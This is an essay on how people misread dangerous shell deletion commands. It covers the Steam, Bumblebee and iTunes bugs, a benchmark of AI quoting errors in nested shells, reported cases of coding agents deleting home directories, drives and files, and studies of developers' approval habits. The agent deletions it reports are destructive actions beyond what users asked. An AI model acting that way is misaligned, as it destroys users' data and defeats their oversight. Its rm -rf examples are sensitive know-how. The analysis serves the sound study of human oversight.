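The rest prints a message and exits if the variable is empty, and otherwise deletes Steam's files. `-z` tests for an empty value. The test is missing a space before the closing bracket but still works, though surely not in the way its author intended. When `STEAMROOT` is empty, `"$STEAMROOT"]` expands to `]`, which closes the test. The shell then evaluates `[ -z ]`, which is true because a single non-empty word counts as true, and the script exits safely. When `STEAMROOT` has a value, the test reports a missing bracket and the script deletes the files, as it should. A reader who notices the missing space will probably expect the test to fail even when the variable is empty, and the script to go on to the deletion.

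### How the press explained the line

Some reports in January 2015 described the bug well. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) explains that the line deletes the files under Steam's directory and that the variable "expands as empty", though it gets the option's name slightly wrong, as `--reset_steam`. A press report copied into a GOG forum also correctly identifies an empty variable as the cause.

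The line removes only the visible contents of the `STEAMROOT` directory. It leaves the directory itself and anything hidden directly inside it, which is why the script could keep the user's games in `.save`. Other reports misread the line, including CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files on your PC*, which claims that it removes the directory and all its subdirectories.

CIO also writes that if the folder "is not there", the computer interprets the command as `rm -rf "/"*`. According to a forum copy of Phoronix's *Major Steam bug deletes all user files from HDD*, the system interprets the command's failure as an instruction to delete everything. The shell has no such rule. If `STEAMROOT` is `/home/ann/Steam` and that folder doesn't exist, the pattern `/home/ann/Steam/*` matches nothing. By default, Bash then passes the pattern unchanged to `rm`, which finds no such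 file and deletes nothing.

These reports describe a missing value as a missing folder. When Ann runs `bash steam.sh`, the Steam folder exists and she is in it, but the variable is empty. Someone who believed the reports might check that the folder exists and wrongly conclude that the line is safe.

Fulton's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive* prints the line without its asterisk, as `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"`. If the variable were empty, GNU `rm` would refuse to delete `/` and print an error, whereas the line with the asterisk would delete the user's files.

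PC Perspective's *Steam for Linux will teach you the difference between backups and redundancy* (2015) calls the slash unnecessary. Without it, the line would be `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*`, which deletes everything whose path begins with the value of `STEAMROOT`. If that value is `/home/ann/Steam`, the command deletes the folder itself and also others such as `/home/ann/Steam-backup`. If the value is empty, it deletes the visible contents of the current directory, which is less than `/*` would match but still bad if the current directory is Ann's home.

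Techgage guessed that if Steam doesn't detect the folder, it deletes the home folder instead. Two of the users had lost roughly that, but nothing in the line refers to a home folder.

These explanations are examples of how people misread a line, but we can't use them to estimate how often experts do. Journalists were writing quickly for general readers and relied on one another. CIO, for example, garbles an explanation that it credits to bit-tech, and admits that it couldn't test the bug.

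### A stray space in Bumblebee's installer

Bumblebee is software for Linux laptops with two graphics chips. In 2011 its installer contained this line in the part for Ubuntu:

`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The author meant `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`. The space after `/usr` splits the path into two arguments, so `rm` deletes `/usr`, where Linux keeps most of its programs, and then tries to delete a path under `/lib`. `rm`'s protection of `/` doesn't apply to `/usr`, and file permissions didn't prevent the deletion because the installer ran as root. According to Huynh, the author explained that he "was very tired that night".

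On 25 May 2011 a tester, Julien-Charles Lévesque, wrote to a mailing list that the installation had stopped halfway and left him with no `/usr` directory (quoted in Martin, 2011, *nvidia/nvidia systems*). His message doesn't mention the cause, but the symptoms fit this line very well.

Unlike Steam's bug, this one doesn't depend on a variable or on the state of the machine. Anyone who knows that `rm` accepts several names can tell from the line alone that it deletes `/usr`. But they would have to notice one space in a script of about 800 lines. The line before it removes another long path, and the line after it contains the correctly written `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg`. People miss a fault like this through inattention, which is not why they misread the order of redirections in `make 2>&1 > out`.

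In MetaFilter's *Colony Collapse Disorder strikes the spacebar* (2011), a commenter called the bug a good example of why people should always quote paths. Quoting the whole path would have made the stray space part of a single name that doesn't exist, and `rm` would have deleted nothing. But the line contains no variable, so the common advice to quote variables wouldn't have prompted the author to add quotation marks.

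### A disk name in the iTunes 2 installer

The Los Angeles Times' *Disastrous Bug Yields Key Lessons* reports that Apple posted iTunes 2, its music program, on 2 November 2001, and that some people who installed it on Mac OS X found their hard drives erased. Apple withdrew the installer on Saturday morning and released a corrected version by that afternoon, according to The Mac Observer's *Installer Glitch In iTunes 2 For Mac OS X*. In a notice that appears in Neowin's *iTunes installer kills extra partitions!*, Apple said that only Macs with more than one disk or partition were at risk.

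Benson (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple*, quotes the part of the installer that removed an older copy of iTunes. On one line, it would look like this:

`if [ -e $2Applications/iTunes.app ] ; then rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app 2> /dev/null ; fi`

`$2` is the path of the disk the user chose, and it has no quotation marks around it, so the shell splits it at any space. A comment in Slashdot's *iTunes 2.0 Installer Deletes Hard Drives* gives the example of a Mac with disks named `Disk` and `Disk 1`. If the user installs iTunes on `Disk 1`, whose path would be `/Volumes/Disk 1/`, `rm` receives `/Volumes/Disk` and `1/Applications/iTunes.app` as separate arguments and erases `Disk`.

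A space at the beginning of a disk's name could do more damage, a case Adam Engst singles out in a quote in 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2*. A disk named ` Music` would have the path `/Volumes/ Music/`, so the first argument to `rm` would be `/Volumes/`, the directory where Mac OS X attaches additional disks.

*Risks of the space character in Unix filenames* (Spinellis, 2001) traces the bug to the shell's default handling of file names. The usual advice, to put quotation marks around the path, would have worked here, because `rm` would have received one argument and deleted only iTunes.

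The test before `rm` has no quotation marks either, so for `Disk 1` it receives two names after `-e`. In Bash, the test would fail with an error and `rm` would never run. But people did lose their files, and POSIX doesn't specify the result of such a test, so the shell on Macs in 2001 may have ignored the extra name. Someone who knew Bash well could have noticed the missing quotation marks and still wrongly concluded that the deletion was impossible.

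### What case reports leave out

These cases show that lines like these can reach the public without their authors noticing the mistake, but we don't know how many other people read them first. Apple and Valve may have had several programmers review each change, or none. Anyone with Steam on Linux could also have read `steam.sh`, but there is no record of how many did or what they thought.

After keyvin reported the loss, readers of the issue soon found the line and suggested that the variable was empty. This shows that some people could read the line correctly when they knew files had disappeared and were looking for the command responsible. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would have questioned the line before any files were lost.

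People are also much less likely to write about a dangerous line that was caught in time. Huynh gives one example from 2015, in which a script for restarting Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, contained `rm -rf $SQUID_PIDFILE_DIR/*`. On Red Hat's version of Linux, this deleted the system's files. Red Hat's quality-assurance team caught the bug before release. The bug report's title describes what happens when Squid restarts, so the testers probably found the bug by running the script rather than by reading it.

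Debian's developers made a similar error with spaces in file names. Wichert Akkerman described it in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple*, but he knew of nobody who had lost files because of it. He thought file names with spaces were quite rare.

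## Quoting and deletion errors in commands written by AI agents

Steam's deletion line was in a script that anyone could open, and readers studied it after the first reports. An AI agent usually writes a new command for each step of its work, and only the person at the approval prompt has a chance to read it beforehand. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably AI models write such commands. The strongest models rarely made quoting mistakes when a single shell ran the command, but most of their commands failed when a second shell (a nested parser) interpreted the text again. The person reading the command may not know that the second shell is there.

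### Correct in one shell and wrong in two

Suppose an agent has to delete `old notes.txt` and writes `rm "old notes.txt"`. Run directly, the command does exactly that. But the software that runs the agent's commands might insert the text into another command, between double quotes:

`bash -c "rm "old notes.txt""`

`bash -c` starts a second Bash to run a piece of text. Putting quotation marks around a file name that contains a space is normally correct, but here the first shell takes the mark before `old` as the end of the quotation that began before `rm`, so the space after `old` ends the argument. The second shell then runs `rm old`, which tries to delete a file called `old`.

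An agent that knows about the outer command can put backslashes before its own quotation marks, but then the text no longer works directly:

| Text the agent writes | Run directly | Inserted into `bash -c "..."` |
|---|---|---|
| `rm "old notes.txt"` | deletes `old notes.txt` | tries to delete `old` |
| `rm \"old notes.txt\"` | tries to delete `"old` and `notes.txt"` | deletes `old notes.txt` |
| `rm 'old notes.txt'` | deletes `old notes.txt` | deletes `old notes.txt` |

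Single quotes work in both cases here because the first shell treats them as ordinary characters inside double quotes. They would fail if the outer command used single quotes too, and they don't stop the first shell from expanding variables. For example, `awk '{print $1}' names.txt` normally prints the first word of each line. Inside `bash -c "..."`, the first shell replaces `$1` with its own first argument, which is usually empty. `awk` then receives `{print }`, prints whole lines and exits with status zero.

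Commands often pass through a second shell. For example, `ssh` runs a command on a remote machine, where another shell interprets it. In `ssh server "rm -rf $dir/*"`, the local shell supplies the value of `dir`, and the shell on the server expands the pattern. To predict what the command deletes, a reader has to know the local value of `dir` and the files on the server. If `dir` has no value locally, the server runs `rm -rf /*`.

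### How the benchmark works

QuoteBench has 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing a file, renaming files and recording a change in Git. Each family has one harmless task and three that add hazards, for example quotation marks, line breaks or file names that begin with a hyphen. In one of the harder tasks, the model has to create a file containing an exact text that includes a backslash, both kinds of quotation mark, `$(pwd)` and the word `date` between backticks. If the model puts this text in double quotes after `echo`, the shell runs `date` and `pwd` as commands, and the double quote within the text ends the string early.

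Li and colleagues based the families on real failures. They collected 86 incidents from their own sessions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. They also screened 412 public reports, of which they kept 17 as clear cases of a model constructing a Bash command wrongly. Five of those 17 involved a second shell. They meant the collection to cover the different kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often each kind occurs.

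The model gets one attempt at each task. A program then checks the final state exactly, including the bytes in each file, the arguments a program received and whether any extra files appeared. Any command that produces the right state passes. This is fairer than the scoring in Doane's experiments, which rejected working commands for being too long. Li and colleagues also tested the checks by damaging correct results in 197 ways, and the checks rejected every one.

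Checking the final state is necessary because failed commands often return zero, and an agent that looked only at the exit status would report them as successes. In a separate set of runs without the added shell, 23.4 to 47.0% of the failing runs returned zero, depending on how the model submitted the command and whether the machine had the GNU or the macOS versions of the standard tools. Each group of 4,368 runs had only 116 to 222 failures.

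In the main experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write two commands for every task. In one prompt, they told the model that its reply would run directly. In the other, they told it in a single sentence that the software would insert the reply between double quotes in `bash -c "..."`, and they gave no advice about quoting. They then ran both commands directly and inside the wrapper. When a command works directly but fails inside the wrapper, the added shell must be the cause, because the command is the same.

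### What the second shell did to correct commands

These are the percentages of tasks that each model passed, with commands that it wrote at the end of July 2026:

| Model | Written for direct use, run directly | The same commands, nested | Written for nesting, nested | Written for nesting, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
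| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

The first six models passed between 91.1% and 100% of the tasks when their commands ran directly. Adding the second shell lowered the success rates of all eight models by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Success on the harmless tasks alone fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, so strange file names and awkward text were not the only cause. Models also use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands, usually correctly.

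Six of the models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points when told about the wrapper, while Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly worse. The six that improved had adapted their commands to the wrapper, so those commands passed far fewer tasks when run directly. The adaptation also depended on the type of quotes the wrapper used. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol was told that the wrapper used single quotes, and 53 of its 56 commands worked in that wrapper, but only ten of the same commands worked in one that used double quotes.

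A model needs information about a second shell to allow for it. When the prompt mentioned the wrapper, Opus 4.8's score rose from 39.3% at the lowest effort setting to 94.6% at the highest. Without that mention, the share of its commands that still worked when nested hardly changed, going from 28.6% to 30.4%. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each passed all 56 nested tasks at their best settings after being told about the wrapper, so the tasks were possible.

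Whoever controls the software that adds the second shell can fix the problem easily. When Li and colleagues properly escaped each command as they inserted it, all 448 commands gave the same result as when run directly. Saving each command in a temporary script and running the script worked equally well.

ShellCheck does not reliably detect commands that fail only when nested. It flagged 34.6% of these commands, and 11.4% of those that still worked when nested. A linter finds no error in `rm "old notes.txt"` because the command is correct on its own. The fault arises when other software inserts the command between quotation marks.

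Replacing shell text with structured instructions, in which the model fills in fields such as a file's name and contents, didn't solve the problem either. In a small trial with two models, structured instructions passed 25 of 36 tasks, compared with 35 of 36 for ordinary commands. Most of the failures happened because the model copied the markers around the required text into the text itself. With so few tasks, the trial is weak evidence of how well a more polished set of instructions might work.

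### What the person at the prompt can know

QuoteBench tests models, so its percentages don't measure how accurately people read commands. But they do show that someone can read a command correctly and still mispredict its result. Of the 448 commands written for direct use, 415 worked when run directly, but 292 of those (70%) failed when nested in a wrapper. Someone who understood all 415 perfectly but didn't know about the wrapper would have expected them all to work.

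A person may also reject a correct command. If the agent knows about the wrapper, an approval prompt might show `rm \"old notes.txt\"`. Someone who knows the shell's rules would probably read this as naming two files with stray quotation marks and refuse it, even though it would have worked correctly.

It is hard to estimate how often the text on display passes through a hidden shell. Li and colleagues inspected the code of six public agent systems:

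- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives the command to a shell as the text after `-c`.
- SWE-agent sends it to a Bash session that stays open.
- LangChain writes it to a shell's standard input.
- Terminal-Bench types it into a terminal.
- AutoGen saves the code in a temporary file and runs the file.
- OpenHands, in the part they examined, splits the text into arguments itself and starts the program without a shell.

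None of these descriptions matches the benchmark's wrapper, which puts the command between double quotes without escaping it. A wrapper like that seems more likely where a user or company has added its own layer, for example to send every command to a container.

In a session that stays open, variables and directory changes from earlier commands still apply, so a reader may not be able to predict the result from the latest command alone. Without a shell, `rm *.tmp` would try to delete a file literally named `*.tmp`.

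Perhaps more often, the agent writes the second shell into its own command, as in `ssh server "..."`. The person can then see both layers, but has to work through expansion and quote removal twice to find the result. When Li and colleagues ran the models' direct commands through a real `ssh` connection, the drop in success was the same as in the artificial wrapper for seven of the eight models and differed by one task for the eighth.

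Their 12,999 published records, each with a command and its checked outcome, could also support a direct test of reading. A researcher could show people some of these commands, tell half the people about the wrapper, and ask everyone what state the files will be in afterwards. The results would show how often people misread the text and how often they only lacked the information about the second shell.

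### Deletions with the wrong path in the command

Most reports of agents deleting files come from the users who lost the files, and often the only record of the command is the agent's own account. None of the reports below establishes that a person read the command and allowed it. The reports therefore show what a reader would have to notice, but they are not evidence that people misread these commands.

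On 8 December 2025, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, an article from a company that sells software for isolating programs, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old project. Afterwards Claude looked at the log and said that this command had run, in a reply that Willison (2025) also quotes:

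`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory. The first three arguments are folders in the project, but the fourth is the user's entire home directory. The error is visible in the command itself, and no variable or setting could have made the command safe. We don't know whether the user saw or approved the command before it ran.

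Walker, a developer who wrote about the case, thought the first half of the command looked fine. He called the mistake "pretty obvious" but could imagine missing a similar one in a longer script. He already knew that the command had wiped a home directory, so we can't tell whether he would have stopped it. He also pointed out that anyone who had already given the agent permission to use `rm` would have had no chance to stop the command.

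Missing quotation marks could cause the same loss. If an agent tried to delete a directory named `~` by running `rm -rf ~`, the shell would give `rm` the path of the home directory instead. Either `rm -rf '~'` or `rm -rf ./~` would delete the right directory. A person who had just seen `~` in a list of files could easily think that `rm -rf ~` referred to that directory.

The deletion that AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* records happened on Windows on 27 November 2025. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was using Google's Antigravity to build a program for sorting photographs. While clearing the project's temporary files, the agent ran:

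`rmdir /s /q d:\`

Tassos M, a developer, reported on Reddit that Google's Antigravity AI had deleted the contents of a D: drive. The command's path was the whole drive. Its `/s` option deletes a folder with all its contents, and `/q` stops Windows from asking for confirmation. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* says that the agent was in Turbo mode, which lets it run commands without waiting for approval. Google said it was investigating.

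A press report in the AI Incident Database attributes the wrong target to a "path parsing error", based on the agent's own review of its logs. The report doesn't identify the program that misread the path. If the agent wrote `d:\`, a person could have seen the mistake at an approval prompt. If another program shortened a longer path after the agent wrote it, the prompt might have shown the correct folder, as with QuoteBench's nested commands.

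In a case from August 2026, the command was quoted correctly but named the wrong folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* relies on the account of one Reddit user, Ecstatic-Big5126, who had asked for a backup. The agent thought it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it with `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, but that path was the user's own profile folder. The article doesn't say whether anyone approved the command. A shell expert who didn't know the computer might have seen nothing wrong with it, but even a beginner would probably have recognised their own profile folder.

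### Deletions of `$HOME` by GPT-5.6

OpenAI confirmed a group of deletions in July 2026. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports two of the complaints. Investor Matt Shumer said that GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and developer Bruno Lemos said that it had deleted his production database.

Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, said the deletions most often happened when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can change) and no automatic review of its actions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the home directory, to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. With those settings, presumably nobody approved the deletions one by one.

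His explanation doesn't include a command, so we can't say whether a reader could have seen the fault. The shell's rules allow at least two possibilities. The first is a line like this:

`HOME=/tmp/work rm -rf "$HOME"`

The command `HOME=/tmp/work rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the user's real home directory, because the shell expands `"$HOME"` before the assignment takes effect. To a reader who doesn't know this rule, the command appears to set `HOME` to a temporary directory and then delete that directory. It would do that if there were a semicolon after `/tmp/work`.

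The agent may instead have set `HOME` in one command and run `rm -rf "$HOME"` in a later one. If the software started a new shell for each command, `HOME` would have had its usual value again by then. A person who saw only the second command would correctly expect it to delete the home directory, but someone who remembered the first might wrongly think it was safe.

Techzine connects OpenAI's explanation with the developer who lost nearly everything on his Mac. The explanation fits the lost database much less well, since production databases are not usually kept in someone's home directory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes `$HOME` as a temporary directory variable, though the model was only trying to make it one. A reader who believed that description would probably see nothing wrong with `rm -rf "$HOME"`.

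### When the deletion line is not enough

In another case from August 2026, the agent was testing a safeguard against exactly this kind of deletion. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script that would clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude checked whether the script would recognise the home directory as a dangerous target, and it did. The test then cleaned up after itself, using a variable that still held the path of the home directory. The article doesn't print the code, but the fault could look like this:

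`target="$HOME"; check "$target"; rm -rf "$target"`

Here `check` stands for the safeguard. On its own, `rm -rf "$target"` is an ordinary way to remove a test folder. As with Steam's script, a reader has to find the variable's earlier assignment to see the danger. Guillemot stopped the process too late to prevent data loss but recovered most of his data afterward. It is unclear from the article whether he had approved the test.

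A user on Google's developer forum reported a fault that was easier to find but just as easy to overlook, in *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*. The agent ran a Python command equivalent to:

`open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`

This command empties the file before reading it, because Python opens the file for writing first. `sort f > f` has the same mistake. The command looks as if it reads the file, changes the text and writes it back. It affected about 54 source files, many of which ended up containing only a line break. It is unclear from the report whether a person had approved the command.

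TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a deletion error that even the full text of a script would not have revealed. A developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to other folders, and these led back to the originals. When the agent deleted the old copy, it followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files. To predict this, a reader would have had to know that the folders were junctions and that this method of deletion would follow them. The developer reported the incident on Reddit, and the article doesn't mention an approval.

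## How developers decide whether to approve an agent's command

Three recent studies asked developers what they do at approval prompts, and one experiment put a dangerous command into a prompt to see who would refuse it. None of them tested whether people could correctly say what a command would do. Their percentages therefore describe attention and decisions, and are only indirect evidence of reading accuracy.

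### What developers look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, most of them with at least six years in the industry, and then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether they recognised the same habits. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure, said how they handle these requests. They could choose several answers:

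| What they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read the request carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check which file it names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or the title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Checking the named file works well for `rm report.txt` but badly for `rm -rf $dir/*`, which names no file, and for `find . -name "*.log" | xargs rm`, where the names appear only when the command runs. The survey combined the command and the title in one answer, so we can't tell how many of that quarter read the command itself. A title may describe the agent's goal and leave out what the command will do.

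The answers also depend on the question. When asked about permissions in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Of the full survey sample, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behave, while almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate their understanding. The survey question about understanding also covered agents in general, so someone could answer it confidently without knowing what `2>&1` does.

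Interviewees said that unfamiliar commands and wildcard patterns were among the requests that make them hesitate. The study doesn't test whether people misread such commands more often than others. The closest it comes to reporting a misreading is one interviewee's account of approving an action and then watching the agent do something they didn't expect. The interviewee may have misread the command, the machine may have been in an unexpected state, or the agent may have described the action misleadingly.

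### When they look more closely

Developers say they scrutinize risky requests more than others. In the same survey, 76.6% check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when the request is unexpected. More than half would never grant root access, while 98.1% are more willing to allow actions that only read.

This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but the developer first has to recognise which commands only read. `find` searches and `sort` orders lines, so someone who judges by the first word might approve `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` and `sort f > f`, both of which destroy data.

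*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, such as reading secrets, changing production settings and running destructive or privileged commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of the seven kinds without close review. The sample excludes nearly two-thirds of the submissions, which were discarded as incomplete, too fast or otherwise suspicious.

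The 64% includes people who skip close review for only one kind of action, such as someone who lets an agent open web pages unchecked but studies every shell command. For any single kind of action, the share ranged from 21% (reading secrets and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

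Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference could easily be chance. Someone reviewing finished code can see what changed and come back to it later, whereas someone approving a command has to interrupt other work and predict what the command will do. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands without close review.

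Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey was taken at a single time, so it can't show whether developers heard about the dangers before or after they began approving actions this way. One of Salerno's interviewees, however, said that horror stories about agents had made them more cautious.

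The third study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), is older and smaller. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. Most never deliberately watched the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked only glanced at it. The researchers suspect this is partly because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

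To check finished work, these developers used shortcuts that suit code better than commands. They read the agent's plan instead of everything it did, but `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` looks consistent with a plan to delete temporary files, even though it deletes everything in the current directory. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests run after the command, too late to prevent damage, and they can all pass even if the command has deleted files they don't use, such as the developer's photographs.

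Some developers deferred to the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One who had never used a particular library said, "I usually will have to trust the model". An interviewee in Salerno's study did the opposite, reading unfamiliar requests more carefully. Both habits could lead to the same wrong approval, because a person can't apply a rule they never learned, however carefully they read.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

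Researchers and journalists, including Salerno and colleagues, often illustrate approval fatigue with the claim that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about a feature that lets a model make most of these decisions instead of the user. The article doesn't say how the figure was measured, over what period, or from how many users and prompts. Claude Code asks for permission to modify files as well as to run commands, so the figure presumably covers both.

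In August 2026, Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is so high that many users must be clicking without reading. We can't tell whether, since the earlier article, users had become less careful, the agent had started proposing better commands, or Anthropic had changed how it counted.

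Neither percentage measures reading. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, ten of the commands are harmful, and the developer approves 930. The ten may all be among the 70 refusals, or none of them may be:

| Developer | Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused | Harmful, approved | Harmless, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful command | 10 | 60 | 0 | 930 |
| Catches none | 0 | 70 | 10 | 920 |

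Both developers approve 93% of commands. An ideal reader who refused only the ten harmful commands would approve 99%, which is higher than the rate that worries Anthropic.

We can conclude from an approval rate alone that developers approved harmful commands only if there were more harmful commands than refusals. If 100 of the 1,000 commands had been harmful, developers would have approved at least 30 of them, because they refused only 70 commands. Neither article gives the share of prompts that were harmful, so we can't apply this test to the real figures.

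Developers also refuse commands for reasons other than danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run something risky. A developer who refuses often may therefore be particular about how the agent does the job.

The approval rate also depends on which commands trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain Bash commands run without approval. A developer who has no rule for running tests will approve many more prompts for harmless commands than one who does, even if both read commands equally well.

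Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the 39% of plans that users reject, and infers that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but the rates could also differ because a plan covers a whole task, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different approach. Users often have no reason to reject a command that lists a directory.

### Three reasons for a wrong approval

Suppose a developer approves `cd build; rm -rf *` in a project that has no `build` directory, and loses the source code. There are three ways this could have happened:

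- Not reading: the developer saw another prompt and pressed the key.
- Misreading: the developer read the line but thought that `rm` would run only if `cd` succeeded.
- Not knowing the machine's state: the developer knew that `rm` would run either way but believed that `build` existed.

The approval looks the same in a log each time. Strictly speaking, only misreading the command is a failure of reading accuracy, but a developer who doesn't know the machine's state will also predict the wrong result.

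Even an expert can misjudge a command without enough information about the machine. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove the products of an earlier build and compile again. A file called the Makefile defines what `clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes only the `build` directory, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. The approval prompt is the same for both, so a developer who downloaded the project yesterday probably won't know what the command will delete, though one who wrote the Makefile will.

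The surveys and interviews can detect only when developers don't read a command, and only if the developers notice and admit it. Someone who misreads a semicolon believes they have read the line correctly and will tell a researcher so. In Dhanorkar's interviews, a few developers admitted that they lacked the knowledge to check something, but those gaps were in programming languages and libraries, not the shell. Approval rates don't show which approvals were wrong, so they can't identify any of the three reasons.

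Anthropic's experiment is more informative because the right answer, refusing the command, was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

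Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People don't forget what commands do within a session, so the decline suggests that many had stopped reading them. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Even early on, about five in six testers approved the command, and we can't tell whether they misread it or didn't read it. The article doesn't print the commands, or report how well the testers knew the shell or how many harmless prompts they refused. If the danger was apparent from the text alone, as "clearly" implies, the testers' ignorance of the machine's state explains little. But they were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so some may have understood the command and not cared. Anthropic was also using the result to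 justify making its automatic check the default, which is a reason to want the study repeated independently.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The prompts described each action in plain language, so participants didn't have to read shell commands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

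The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested ones 59.6% of the time. They let about 40% through even though they didn't have to interpret semicolons or file patterns. Some probably didn't read the descriptions properly, and others may have approved insurance because they thought it was a good idea. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm the flight, which would do little harm. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that people can approve unrequested actions even when the text is easy to understand.

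This 59.6% and the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment come from different participants, tasks and actions, so the gap between them doesn't show that plain language makes people four times as good at catching mistakes. Yan's participants also had more reason to be suspicious, because seven of the 18 actions they saw were unrequested.

An experimenter could separate the three reasons for approving a dangerous command by planting one, as Anthropic did, and then questioning everyone who approved it. A person who can't recall what the line said probably didn't read it. A person who says that `rm` runs only if `cd` succeeds has misread it. A person who says "it deletes whatever is in the current directory if `build` is missing, but I thought `build` was there" understood the line but didn't know that `build` was missing.

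### How much an approval is worth

One view is that approval works well enough when the commands are short and the developer knows them. Most prompts are harmless, so we should expect a high approval rate. Developers also report looking harder at deletions and at anything unexpected. They know what they asked for and often what is in their directories, which the text of a command doesn't show. In Salerno's survey, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to allow a request that didn't match the task. A developer who asked for a spelling correction can refuse any `rm -rf` command without working out exactly what it would delete.

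Anthropic's engineering article gives this view some support. It calls handing the decision to the automatic check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, because the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had denied the action, so people do catch dangerous actions in ordinary work. But the article doesn't say how many similar actions employees approved.

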